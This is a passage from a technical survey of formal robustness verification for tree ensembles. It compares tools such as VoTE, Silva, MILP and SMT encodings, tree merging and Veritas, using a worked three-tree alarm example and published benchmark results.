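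The way an ensemble is trained can greatly affect verification time. In the 2020 experiment, VoTE took 5 seconds to verify a boosted ensemble of 50 trees of depth 10 and found it robust on 92.4% of the images. In 2019, VoTE took 23,292 seconds on a boosted ensemble of the same size and found it robust on only 16.0%. Ranzato and Zanella used the training library's default learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their first digit study. The different learning rates may explain the difference in results, but neither team investigated this.

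The time limits also differed. Silva had 60 seconds per image, whereas VoTE had 7 hours for the whole test set and no limit per image. On the forest of 75 trees, Silva reported a robustness of 19.8% plus or minus 0.4 points, so it left about 80 of the 10,000 images unsolved. At 60 seconds each, those images would have taken about 4,800 of its 8,289 seconds. VoTE could have used up its 7 hours on a few such images, so its timeout doesn't show that it was slower on the rest.

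In their April 2021 review, Urban and Miné repeated the conclusion that Silva is generally faster. The 2020 experiment is weak evidence for this, because the models and time limits differed and Silva's developers ran the test. A fair comparison would run both tools on identical models with the same time limit per image.

In a later rotated-digit experiment by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, VoTE took 1.8 seconds to verify a random forest of 20 trees of depth 5 and 168 seconds to verify a boosted ensemble of the same size. The boosted ensemble took almost 13 times as long to verify with 20 trees as with 15.

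*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) compared CARVE-GBM, a verifier that works only on specially trained ensembles, with Silva, which ran on conventional ensembles of the same size. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, CARVE-GBM took 4 seconds at the largest perturbation size, and Silva took about a thousand times as long. But Silva was very efficient on images of handwritten digits, which have the same number of pixels, so the number of features alone is a poor predictor of verification time.

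### Running the search in parallel

Refinement is easy to divide among processors because the pieces of a region don't overlap and each can be verified independently. The simplest approach gives each processor core a different test image. But if one image takes 34% of the total time, as in the slow 2019 run, this approach can make verification at most about three times faster, however many cores there are. A larger speedup requires several cores to share the pieces of that image.

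Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that VoTE's computations can always run in parallel because the algorithm needs little memory, although they didn't do this in their own experiments. In the whole-image experiment, increasing a random forest from 25 to 50 trees of depth 10 multiplied the running time by about 636. If the time grows by the same factor with each added tree, 32 cores with a perfect 32-fold speedup could handle only about 13 more trees than one core in the same time.

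## Exact answers from constraint solvers

VoTE and Silva use search algorithms designed for trees, but an engineer can instead translate the ensemble and the requirement into constraints for a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, so it can compute the robust radius directly. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers and truth values, so it can check for a counterexample within a given perturbation size.

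### The alarm as a MILP

Kantchelian and colleagues devised the standard MILP encoding for tree ensembles. The three-tree alarm gives no alert at (0.50, 0.50), so the task is to find the nearest input that triggers one.

Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the new input passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Trees that share a test share the variable. The alarm needs four:

- p1: x1 is at most 0.45
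- p2: x1 is at most 0.55
- p3: x2 is at most 0.58
- p4: x2 is at most 0.70

An input with x1 at most 0.45 also has x1 at most 0.55, so p1 = 1 and p2 = 0 would be contradictory. Two constraints exclude such settings:

p1 ≤ p2 and p3 ≤ p4.

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Let a1 and a2 stand for tree A's leaves (+1 and −2), b1 and b2 for tree B's (−2 and +1), and c1, c2 and c3 for tree C's (−1, +0.5 and +2). The following constraints select one leaf per tree and make it agree with the tests:

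- a1 + a2 = 1 and a1 = p1
- b1 + b2 = 1 and b1 = p2
- c1 + c2 + c3 = 1, c1 = p3 and c2 ≤ p4 ≤ 1 − c3

The class must change, so the leaf values have to add up to an alert:

a1 − 2a2 − 2b1 + b2 − c1 + 0.5c2 + 2c3 ≥ 0.

An alert needs a sum above 0, but no combination of the alarm's leaves adds up to exactly 0, so "at least 0" means the same here.

The solver then minimizes the perturbation r, which for L∞ must be at least as large as the change in each feature:

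- r ≥ 0.05p1 + 0.05(1 − p2)
- r ≥ 0.08(1 − p3) + 0.12(1 − p4)

The first line gives 0.05 if x1 leaves the middle strip on either side. In the second line, x2 must rise by 0.08 to pass 0.58 and by another 0.12 to pass 0.70.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Trees A and B together contribute 3p1 − 3p2 − 1, which is at most −1 because p1 ≤ p2. Tree C must therefore contribute at least 1, which only its +2 leaf does. That leaf requires p3 = p4 = 0, so r is at least 0.20. Setting p1 = p2 = 1 satisfies the remaining constraints with a change of only 0.05 in x1, so the robust radius is 0.20.

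The other distances need only different weights. Even L2 works in a linear program, because the smallest change that moves a feature into a given interval is a fixed number, which the engineer can square in advance. The engineer can also add constraints that exclude impossible inputs, for example by requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be "yes".

### Branching and early stopping

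The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets every variable take any value between 0 and 1. This easier problem, called the relaxation, is an ordinary linear program. Its minimum can't be higher than the original problem's minimum, because every solution of the original problem is still allowed.

For the alarm, the relaxation gives r = 0.12, with p3 = 0 and p4 = 2/3. Tree C is then two thirds in its +0.5 leaf and one third in its +2 leaf, which is impossible for a real input. The solver therefore branches on p4:

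- If p4 = 1, tree C can contribute at most +0.5, so there is no solution.
- If p4 = 0, the relaxation gives r = 0.20, and a whole-number solution achieves it.

No branches remain, so 0.20 is the minimum. In a larger problem, the solver keeps branching and discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. Kantchelian and colleagues require whole numbers only for the threshold variables. Once these are fixed, the constraints force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

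A solver that stops early still provides two bounds on the robust radius. The lowest bound among the unfinished branches is a lower bound, and the best whole-number solution found so far is a counterexample that gives an upper bound. After its first step on the alarm, the solver has proven robustness for a perturbation size of 0.10 but has neither proven nor disproven it for 0.15.

The first lower bound is often weak. Chen and colleagues compared the full MILP with its relaxation on boosted ensembles whose features were scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows averages per input.

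| Dataset | Robust radius | MILP time | Bound from relaxation | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.064 | 0.009 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0002 | 40 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.003 | 332 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 1,150 s | 0.003 | 898 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.00035 | 50 min |

On all nine datasets in the study, the relaxation's bound was about three to eight times too small. The relaxation also saved little time on most of the slow datasets, so it is a poor choice for an engineer who needs a quick lower bound.

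Kantchelian and colleagues trained models to distinguish the digits 2 and 6, then used the commercial solver Gurobi to find the nearest counterexample to each of 100 images. Gurobi found the exact distances for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22. For a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6, trained to resist attacks, the solver was still branching after a day. They instead reported the best counterexamples found within an hour, starting the solver from counterexamples that a fast attack had produced. The distances to these counterexamples are upper bounds, which can show that a model is vulnerable at a given distance but cannot rule out a closer counterexample.

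These counterexamples were closer than the original ensemble's exact distances in L1, L2 and L∞, which is good evidence that the new model was less robust under those measures. In L0, they were further away than those of any other model. Kantchelian and colleagues concluded that the new model was the most robust in L0, but the solver could have missed closer counterexamples.

### Verification times in the 2025 study

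*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* applied the same encoding to six datasets, using the open-source solver SCIP on a single processor core. It compared ordinary random forests and boosted ensembles with six kinds of ensemble trained for robustness. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. On each dataset, the slowest kind of model took about a hundred times as long as the fastest.

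Verification was roughly ten times faster for ordinary boosted ensembles than for ordinary forests, but the researchers had tuned the number and depth of the trees separately for each training method, so boosting itself may not explain the difference. The boosted ensembles were also less robust on most of the datasets, which may have made them faster to check, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample but has to rule out every branch to prove robustness.

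In a separate experiment from the same study, on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9, verification time grew steeply with model size. Using a tenth as many trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

### SMT encodings and VeriGB

To prove robustness with an SMT solver, an engineer writes a formula stating that a counterexample exists. If no values satisfy the formula, the model is robust in the region. If some do, the solver returns them as the counterexample.

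Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, presented a tool called VeriGB that builds such formulas. Each leaf becomes a list of the comparisons on its path together with its value, and each tree is a choice between its leaves. For the alarm with a perturbation size of 0.21, the formula requires all of the following:

- (x1 ≤ 0.45 and a = 1) or (x1 > 0.45 and a = −2)
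- (x1 ≤ 0.55 and b = −2) or (x1 > 0.55 and b = 1)
- (x2 ≤ 0.58 and c = −1) or (0.58 < x2 ≤ 0.70 and c = 0.5) or (x2 > 0.70 and c = 2)
- x1 and x2 are both between 0.29 and 0.71
- a + b + c > 0

A solver could return x1 = 0.30 and x2 = 0.705, with a = 1, b = −2 and c = 2. For a perturbation size of 0.10, the limits become 0.40 and 0.60, and no values satisfy the formula.

The solver tries out truth values for the comparisons and checks whether any real numbers fit them. If it tries x1 ≤ 0.45 together with x1 > 0.55, no value of x1 fits both, so the solver records the conflict. This rules out all three infeasible leaf combinations at once. Kumar, who uses the same approach for geotechnical requirements, notes that the solver always terminates on formulas of this kind.

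VeriGB shortens the formula by leaving out every leaf that the perturbed input can't reach. For multiclass classifiers, it checks each rival class separately and in parallel, and stops all the checks when one finds a counterexample. Einziger and colleagues describe it as the first tool to verify boosted ensembles, although the MILP from 2016 already gave exact answers for them.

The tests of VeriGB used the SMT solver Z3, with a limit of 10 minutes per input. The table shows results for 200 images of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 256.

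| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proven stable | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

At depth 8, going from 50 to 100 trees lowered the share of images proven stable from 53.5% to 29%. The solver left 41.5% of the images undecided for the larger model, so its true share lies between 29% and 70.5%, and it was not necessarily less stable than the smaller one. The images came from the training set, so the figures could be different for new ones.

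Timeouts were much rarer on traffic signs, at about 1% even for large models, although each image has 3,072 input values and there are 43 classes. VeriGB proved between 78% and 88% of these images stable. In one counterexample, changing each colour value by at most 3 out of 256 made the model classify an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 30 km/h sign. The model's confidence was a poor guide to such failures. One model was 95% confident that an image showed a 1, and after an almost invisible change it was 90% confident that the image showed a 7.

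Einziger and colleagues also verified models that predict house prices. An input passed if changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet moved the predicted price by no more than $100,000. No checks timed out for models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% timed out for models with 500.

In *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) split the input region in two when the solver runs out of time, then run the solver on each half. They split at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable in the two halves. If the engineer stops the process early, the parts that the solver has shown to contain no counterexample are still proven, and the unsolved parts show which inputs are hard to verify.

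### Finding whole ranges of violations

A single counterexample doesn't reveal how far the problem extends. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, wanted to find every input that breaks a requirement, so that a filter could send those inputs to other software. Their method calls an SMT solver repeatedly:

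1. Find a counterexample and treat it as a box of size zero.
2. Ask the solver whether a thin slab next to the box contains a violation. If it does, add the slab to the box. Repeat in both directions along every feature until the box stops growing.
3. If the box is large, cut it along the edges of violation-free slabs found on the way, and discard any piece without a violation.
4. Exclude the box and look for a counterexample elsewhere. Stop when there is none.

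Suppose the alarm must alert whenever x2 is above 0.70. Starting from the counterexample (0.50, 0.80) with slabs 0.01 wide, the box grows until x1 runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and x2 from 0.70 to 1, which is the faulty strip. With slabs 0.04 wide, x1 would run from 0.42 to 0.58, and the filter would also divert inputs that the alarm handles correctly. With either width, every violation lies inside a box once the method has finished.

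Sato and colleagues tried this on an XGBoost model that predicts house prices from seven features, with 100 trees of depth 3. One requirement was that a house with at least 7,000 square feet of living space should cost at least $500,000. The model violated it, and finding the boxes took 822 solver calls and about 18 minutes. Cutting reduced their total volume to 74% of the original, but this figure doesn't measure the share of remaining inputs that violate the requirement. The model met another requirement, that no price should reach $10 million, and the proof took one solver call and less than 2 seconds.

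Time grew quickly with the number of trees:

| Trees of depth 3 | Finding the living-space violations | Proving the price limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,064 s | 1.5 s |
| 150 | 5,770 s | 2.2 s |
| 200 | 25,035 s | 649 s |
| 250 | 54,722 s | 6,966 s |
| 300 | over 24 hours | 52,134 s |

Depth mattered even more. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 with 100 trees raised the time to find all the living-space violations from 18 minutes to almost 5 hours, and depth 5 took about 70 hours. Sato and colleagues consider the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5, but this range applies to finding all the violations. The solver proved the price limit for 100 trees of depth 14 in about 15 hours.

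These requirements also cover the entire input domain. VeriGB could handle larger house-price models within 10 minutes per input partly because it checked only a small region around each house, which rules out many leaves in advance.

### Numerical tolerances and strict inequalities

MILP constraints can express "at most" and "at least", but not "more than". The alarm needs x2 to be more than 0.70, so an input exactly 0.20 away is not yet a counterexample. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore require inputs to go 0.0001 past such thresholds, a margin about as large as the solver's numerical tolerance. The alarm's reported radius would then be 0.2001.

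The margin matters more when the radius is tiny. For the web spam model in Chen and colleagues' table, the 0.0001 margin is 13% of the average radius. The margin can also be larger than the gap between two very close thresholds. An engineer who wants a guaranteed lower bound should leave the margin out and claim robustness only for perturbations strictly smaller than the result.

SMT solvers such as Z3 avoid these problems because they calculate with exact fractions and accept strict inequalities, but the formula must still use the right inequalities. VeriGB looks for an input at which a rival class scores strictly higher than the original class, so it misses inputs where the two scores tie and the classifier picks the rival. Requiring the rival's score to be at least as high would include these inputs but cause an occasional false alarm.

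Most MILP solvers use floating-point numbers and accept solutions that slightly violate a constraint. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) checked SCIP's decisions in exact arithmetic and found that the overwhelming majority were correct. The main exception was subproblems with no exact solution, where SCIP sometimes accepted a slightly invalid one. Tightening the tolerance only partly fixed this.

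In robustness verification, a solution to the constraints is a counterexample, so the ensemble is robust if no solution exists. If the solver returns an invalid solution, the engineer can detect the false alarm by running the ensemble on the supposed counterexample, but still has no proof of robustness. It would be more dangerous if rounding led the solver to discard a branch that contains a real counterexample, because the engineer would then have no input to check.

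*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced a mode that solves MILPs exactly, without tolerances. SCIP can also record its solving steps in a certificate that a separate program can check, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the solver. This check would not catch a mistake in translating the ensemble into constraints.

The deployed ensemble rounds as it adds up the leaf values, but an exact solver doesn't. The engineer can allow for this by having the solver search for sums above a slightly negative number instead of 0. Suppose an ensemble adds up 100 leaf values between −1 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Each addition is off by at most about 0.000006, so the total error is below 0.0006. If the solver proves that no input in the region has an exact sum above −0.001, the deployed ensemble can't raise an alert in that region.

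## Bounding the robust radius by merging trees and by guided search

Exact solvers can spend minutes or hours on a single input, but an engineer often doesn't need the exact robust radius. Suppose a model must be robust to perturbations of up to 0.20, and a verifier proves that the radius at some input is at least 0.25. The model then meets the requirement at that input, whether the true radius is 0.26 or 0.40. But a lower bound can't show that a requirement fails, so this one doesn't determine whether the model is robust to perturbations larger than 0.25. At 0.30, for example, the model would be robust if the true radius is 0.40 but not if it is 0.26.

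A verifier can bound the robust radius by combining a binary search with an upper bound on the ensemble's output. The quickest upper bound to compute is the sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf value, but this sum can be too high because it may combine leaves that no single input can reach together. Merging small groups of trees or searching the most promising leaf combinations first reduces this error without checking every combination.

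### Leaf combinations as cliques in a graph

Chen and colleagues represent the problem as a graph. Every leaf whose box overlaps the region around the test input becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined, and a clique with one leaf per tree is exactly a feasible leaf combination.

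If an input reaches all the leaves in a combination, each pair of their boxes overlaps at that input, so the leaves form a clique. The converse also holds, because boxes share a common input whenever every pair of them overlaps.

Around (0.50, 0.50), with a perturbation size of 0.10, six leaves of the three-tree alarm remain: both leaves of tree A, both leaves of tree B, and the −1 and +0.5 leaves of tree C. An edge joins every pair of leaves from different trees except the +1 leaves of A and B. The graph has six cliques of three leaves, and the highest sum among them is −0.5, so the alarm is robust there.

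Going through all the cliques gives an exact answer, but it takes too long for large ensembles unless they have very few features.

### Merging small groups of trees

The multi-level algorithm by Chen and colleagues lists the cliques only within small groups of trees:

1. Divide the trees into groups of two, three or four.
2. In each group, list every combination of one leaf per tree whose boxes overlap. Replace each combination with a merged leaf, whose box is the intersection of the boxes and whose value is the sum of the values.
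3. Add up the highest merged value from each group. This gives an upper bound on the ensemble's output.
4. If the bound is inconclusive, treat each group as a single tree with the merged leaves and repeat.

The intersection of boxes is another box, so the same overlap test works at every level. The bound is sound because merging removes only combinations that no input can reach. Once a single group contains all the trees, the bound is exact.

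For the alarm with a perturbation size of 0.10, merging trees A and B gives three merged leaves with values −1, −4 and −1. The highest value is −1 and tree C can add at most 0.5, so the bound is −0.5, which is the exact maximum.

Merging trees B and C instead gives four merged leaves with values −3, −1.5, 0 and +1.5. Tree A can add +1, so the bound is +2.5, the same as without merging. The error came from the conflict between A and B, which merging B with C doesn't remove.

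This choice strongly affects the guaranteed radius. With A and B merged, the binary search proves robustness up to the true radius of 0.20. With B and C merged, the proof fails as soon as the region includes the +1 leaves of both A and B, so the guaranteed radius is only 0.05. The published algorithm groups trees in the order they are listed, whether or not they test the same features.

Chen and colleagues also describe a tighter way to combine the groups in step 3. It finds the path with the highest total value that takes one leaf from each group and follows an edge from each group to the next. This excludes conflicts only between neighbouring groups. If the alarm's trees are in the order A, B, C, no path can use the +1 leaves of both A and B, so the bound is −0.5 without merging. In the order A, C, B, a path can go from one +1 leaf to the other through tree C, so the bound is +2.5 again.

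Merging becomes computationally intensive after a few levels. Merging two trees with 256 leaves each can produce up to 65,536 leaves, and merging two such results can produce up to 4.3 billion. The numbers are usually far lower because some leaves conflict with each other and the region is small, but the verifier still has to store all the merged leaves, whereas VoTE's enumeration stores only the boxes on its current path.

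### Speed and tightness of merging

Chen and colleagues compared merging with the exact MILP on boosted ensembles. The table shows averages per input for ensembles trained to resist small perturbations. The times include all ten steps of the binary search.

| Dataset | Trees | Exact radius | MILP time | Bound from merging | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.400 | 0.009 s | 0.399 | 0.001 s |
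| Web spam | 100 | 0.015 | 84 s | 0.011 | 0.3 s |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 0.264 | 615 s | 0.253 | 12.6 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 0.091 | 41 min | 0.071 | 18 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.0084 | 59 min | 0.0063 | 1.4 s |
| Digits, 2 or 6 only | 1,000 | 0.313 | 92 s | 0.308 | 3.7 s |

For the 200-tree digit model, merging took 12.6 seconds per image and the MILP about 10 minutes. At these speeds, a test set of 10,000 images would take 35 hours with merging and 71 days with the MILP. The merging bound for this model came from groups of only four trees.

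On all nine datasets, for both robustly and conventionally trained ensembles, the average bound from merging was between 66% and 100% of the exact radius. The bounds from the MILP's relaxation were much looser. The percentages for the slowest models are approximate, because Chen and colleagues ran the MILP on 50 inputs and merging on 500.

The path method sometimes improved the result. On the robust digit model, it reached an average bound of 0.264 in 7.7 seconds using only pairs of trees. On the conventionally trained HIGGS model, it raised the bound only from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and increased the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

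### Other regions and distances

Merging works for any box-shaped region. Chen and colleagues used this to change one pixel of a digit image at a time, with the others fixed. They call a pixel unimportant for the image if no value of that pixel changes the prediction. A very small change to some pixels might alter the class predicted by the conventionally trained model, while the robustly trained model was less sensitive.

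Unimportant features may still matter when several change together. At (0.50, 0.50), both of the alarm's readings are unimportant, yet changing them together can trigger an alert.

The L1 and L2 distances are harder because their regions aren't boxes. With an L1 perturbation size of 0.22, the input (0.50, 0.50) can reach tree A's +1 leaf, 0.05 away, or tree C's +2 leaf, 0.20 away. The two leaves' boxes overlap, but their intersection is 0.25 away, so no single perturbation of that size reaches both. The verifier therefore has to measure the distance to each merged box and discard those that are too far away.

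Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extend the merging method to these distances in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. The distance to a box is easy to compute. Each feature outside the box's range is moved to the nearest end of that range, and the distance is the total change. But merging trees A and B is no longer enough for the alarm. Their highest merged value is −1 and tree C's highest is +2, which gives an inconclusive bound of +1. We have to merge all three trees to find that the combination is too far away.

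### Veritas: searching the best combinations first

Merging spends much of its time on combinations with low sums, which can't affect the maximum. Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) present in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, goes first to the combinations that could have the highest sums. It builds each combination one tree at a time and keeps a list of unfinished ones. Each has a box, which is the part of the region that reaches all the leaves chosen so far, and an estimate

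f = g + h.

Here g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far, and h is an optimistic estimate of what the remaining trees can add. To compute h, Veritas finds the highest value in each remaining tree among the leaves whose boxes overlap the current box, and adds these values up. It repeatedly takes the combination with the highest f from the list and extends it with every compatible leaf of the next tree. This is A*, a standard search algorithm also used to find shortest routes.

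The estimate h is never too low. Any input in the current box reaches some leaf in each remaining tree, and that leaf's box overlaps the current box, so Veritas includes the leaf when taking the maximum. The highest f on the list is therefore an upper bound on the ensemble's output. If a complete combination reaches the top of the list, its f is its exact sum, and no other combination can exceed it.

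The alarm with a perturbation size of 0.21 around (0.50, 0.50) shows how the search proceeds:

| Leaves chosen so far | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| A: +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A: −2 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| A: +1, B: −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| A: +1, B: −2, C: −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| A: +1, B: −2, C: +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A: +1, B: −2, C: +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Choosing either leaf in tree A lowers the upper bound from +4 to +1. If Veritas continues with the +1 leaf, only tree B's −2 leaf is compatible with it. Adding a leaf from tree C completes the combination, with a sum of +1. Nothing on the list has a higher estimate, so +1 is the maximum. Any input in the combination's box, such as (0.30, 0.705), is a counterexample. Veritas does not have to extend the combination that starts with tree A's −2 leaf.

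With a perturbation size of 0.10, both options for tree A have an estimate of −0.5. The upper bound is already negative after one step, which proves robustness.

### Bounds from both sides

On a large ensemble, this search may run for a long time before it completes any combination. Veritas therefore also runs a variant that uses

f = g + w × h,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. A lower weight favours combinations in which more of the sum is already certain, so the search completes some of them sooner. In the example above, w = 0.5 gives +1 for tree A's +1 leaf and −0.5 for its −2 leaf, which breaks the tie in favour of the leaf that leads quickly to the counterexample. Every complete combination corresponds to real inputs, so its sum is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas raises w each time it finds such a combination and continues from the same list.

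If the engineer stops Veritas early, an upper bound below the threshold still proves robustness, and a lower bound above it comes with a counterexample. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, the result is unknown. Merging produces a counterexample only if it merges all the trees.

Devos and colleagues also state that the true maximum is at most the sum found divided by w. This holds if all leaf values are at least 0, but it can fail otherwise. For the alarm with a perturbation size of 0.10, the true maximum is −0.5. If a search with w = 0.5 found this sum, the formula would give an upper bound of −1, which is too low. To fix this, one can add a constant to all the leaves of each tree so that none are negative, then subtract the total of these constants from the bound. The unweighted search doesn't rely on the formula, and Devos and colleagues prefer its upper bounds because they usually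 improve faster.

### How Veritas compares with merging and MILP

Devos and colleagues measured all three methods on boosted ensembles with the same numbers and depths of trees as Chen and colleagues used. The bounds in the table are percentages of the exact radius, and the times are averages per input.

| Dataset | MILP time | Merging: bound | Merging: time | Veritas: bound | Veritas: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
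| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 46.3% | 2.9 s | 88.1% | 1.5 s |
| Forest cover | 37 s | 56.9% | 2.9 s | 99.2% | 0.5 s |
| Web spam | 36 s | 68.5% | 1.2 s | 94.7% | 1.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85 s | 86.8% | 0.3 s | 90.8% | 6.5 s |
| Handwritten digits | 30 s | 83.5% | 4.3 s | 85.5% | 2.2 s |
| Digits, 2 or 6 only | 0.7 s | 91.7% | 0.07 s | 95.1% | 1.6 s |

Veritas gave the tightest average bound on every dataset, including a seventh that is not in the table. Its lead was large on HIGGS and forest cover but only two percentage points on handwritten digits. Merging was faster on three of the datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, where it was about 25 times faster.

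Merging did worse here than in its developers' tests, where it reached 79% of the exact radius on HIGGS. Devos and colleagues retuned the learning rate, so the models were different, which may explain part of the gap.

The MILP took 30 seconds per digit image, compared with 367 seconds for Chen and colleagues' conventionally trained model, so merging's advantage on digits shrank from 71-fold to 7-fold. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, the MILP returned the exact radius in less time than Veritas needed for a lower bound, a result Devos and colleagues could not explain. It is therefore worth trying a current MILP solver before settling for an approximation.

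But stopping each MILP run when its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours that all the runs took. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact radius.

Veritas is also more predictable. On forest cover, merging took 2.9 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 32 seconds, while the standard deviation for Veritas was 0.07 seconds. In a separate test on ten inputs from this dataset, merging took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels and 11 seconds with three. With four levels, it ran out of memory at 8 GB. Veritas never used more than 150 MB in the main experiments.

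A tighter output bound doesn't always lead to a larger guaranteed radius. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in a preprint of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, ran 1,260 binary searches on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5. Veritas produced a tighter output bound than merging at every step, but this improved the guaranteed radius in only 15.5% of the searches. In the others, both methods' bounds were on the same side of the threshold at every step that affected the radius.

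Veritas's advantage over merging was clearer on harder problems. The preprint also reports results on 2,160 randomly generated problems for each of four datasets, many covering large parts of the input domain. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often.

Devos and colleagues left VoTE and Silva out of their comparisons because those tools check robustness at a given perturbation size and don't estimate the radius. This is a weak reason, since a binary search can turn any such check into an estimate. Silva also explores promising regions first, so it is unclear how much faster Veritas is than the closest alternative.

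### Models with more than two classes

Merging and the original version of Veritas work on a single score, so they handle several classes by comparing two at a time. To test whether class 2 can overtake class 1, the verifier subtracts class 1's score from class 2's and checks whether the difference can be positive.

This is correct for ordinary robustness because, ignoring ties, the prediction changes exactly when at least one rival overtakes the original class. The robust radius is therefore the smallest of the radii for the individual rivals.

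Some requirements concern one wrong class. If a classifier mistakes a red traffic light for amber, a car will probably still slow down, but mistaking red for green could cause a crash. An engineer might therefore want to prove that no image in a region gets the class "green". The usual method checks separately whether green can outscore red and whether it can outscore amber. If either is impossible, green can never win. If both are possible, they might happen only at different inputs, so the method can't tell whether green can win.

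Suppose the region has two parts, and the ensemble gives these scores:

| Part of the region | Red | Amber | Green | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 6 | 4 | amber |
| Right | 6 | 2 | 4 | red |

Green outscores red on the left and amber on the right, so both checks succeed, but the classifier never predicts green. Now suppose there is also a middle part where red and amber score 4 and green scores 5, so the classifier predicts green there. A search for green's largest lead over each rival would still return the left and right parts, because green leads by 2 there and by only 1 in the middle. The two checks give the same results in both cases, although the correct answers differ.

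Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, measured how often this happens. They used seven datasets with 4 to 26 classes and tried every wrong class as the target for thousands of test inputs, which gave 136,000 problems for each type of ensemble. The pairwise method failed to settle 7% to 30% of the problems for boosted ensembles and 9% to 27% for random forests. A synthetic dataset with two features had lower rates, 1.8% and 5.3% respectively.

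The paper describes the 7% to 30% as incorrect results, but its tables classify them as inconclusive. In these cases, the target class could outscore each rival separately, but none of the inputs found was assigned to the target class. An engineer who assumed that the target class was reachable would sometimes be right. For boosted ensembles on handwritten letters, 30% of the problems were inconclusive, with the target class reachable in 14% and unreachable in the other 16%. On handwritten digits, 9% were inconclusive, and the target class was reachable in nearly all of them. The mistakes would be false alarms, so the finding doesn't undermine the robustness proofs from earlier work.

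The repaired version of Veritas considers all the classes in one search. It looks for the input x at which the target class has the largest lead over its strongest rival:

maximize score of target(x) − highest score of any other class(x).

The target class is reachable if the maximum lead is positive, and no input in the region gets that class if it is negative. To estimate the lead for an unfinished combination, Veritas takes the highest reachable leaf value for the target class and the lowest for every other class from each remaining tree. It then subtracts the highest total among the other classes from the target's total. These choices all favour the target, so the estimate is never too low.

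In the two-part example, the initial estimate of green's lead is 4 − 2 = +2, because red and amber can each score as low as 2. After the split, the lead is 4 − 6 = −2 in both parts, which proves that green is unreachable. With the middle part included, the search finds a lead of 5 − 4 = +1 there and returns an input classified as green.

Searching all the classes together takes longer than checking them in pairs for boosted ensembles, which have separate trees for each class. A digit model with 10 trees per class has 100 trees, but a pairwise check involves only 20 of them. The joint search took 0.84 seconds per problem on this model, while the pairwise checks took less than 0.01 seconds. In a random forest, each leaf stores a value for every class, so both methods search the same trees. The joint search was faster on four of the seven datasets, and on handwritten letters it took 0.02 seconds,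 compared with 0.21 for the pairwise checks.

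## Requirements other than robustness to noise

A robustness proof covers only a small region around a chosen input, but engineers often know how a model should behave across a much larger part of the input domain. For example, an alarm may have to stay silent whenever a machine is off, or a hazard model may have to predict at least as much risk for a strong earthquake as for a weak one. A verifier can check such requirements if the engineer writes them as relations between inputs and outputs.

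### Writing a requirement as a check

Many requirements have the form

for every input x in a region R, the pair (x, f(x)) satisfies φ,

where φ is a condition on the input and the output. For local robustness, R is the box around a test input, and φ is that f(x) gives the correct class. In the three-tree alarm, the requirement of no alert when x2 is at most 0.70 has the lower part of the square as R and f(x) ≤ 0 as φ.

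In VoTE's refinement algorithm, only the component that returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure" depends on φ. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call this component the property checker. To verify a new requirement, an engineer writes a new checker and leaves the search unchanged.

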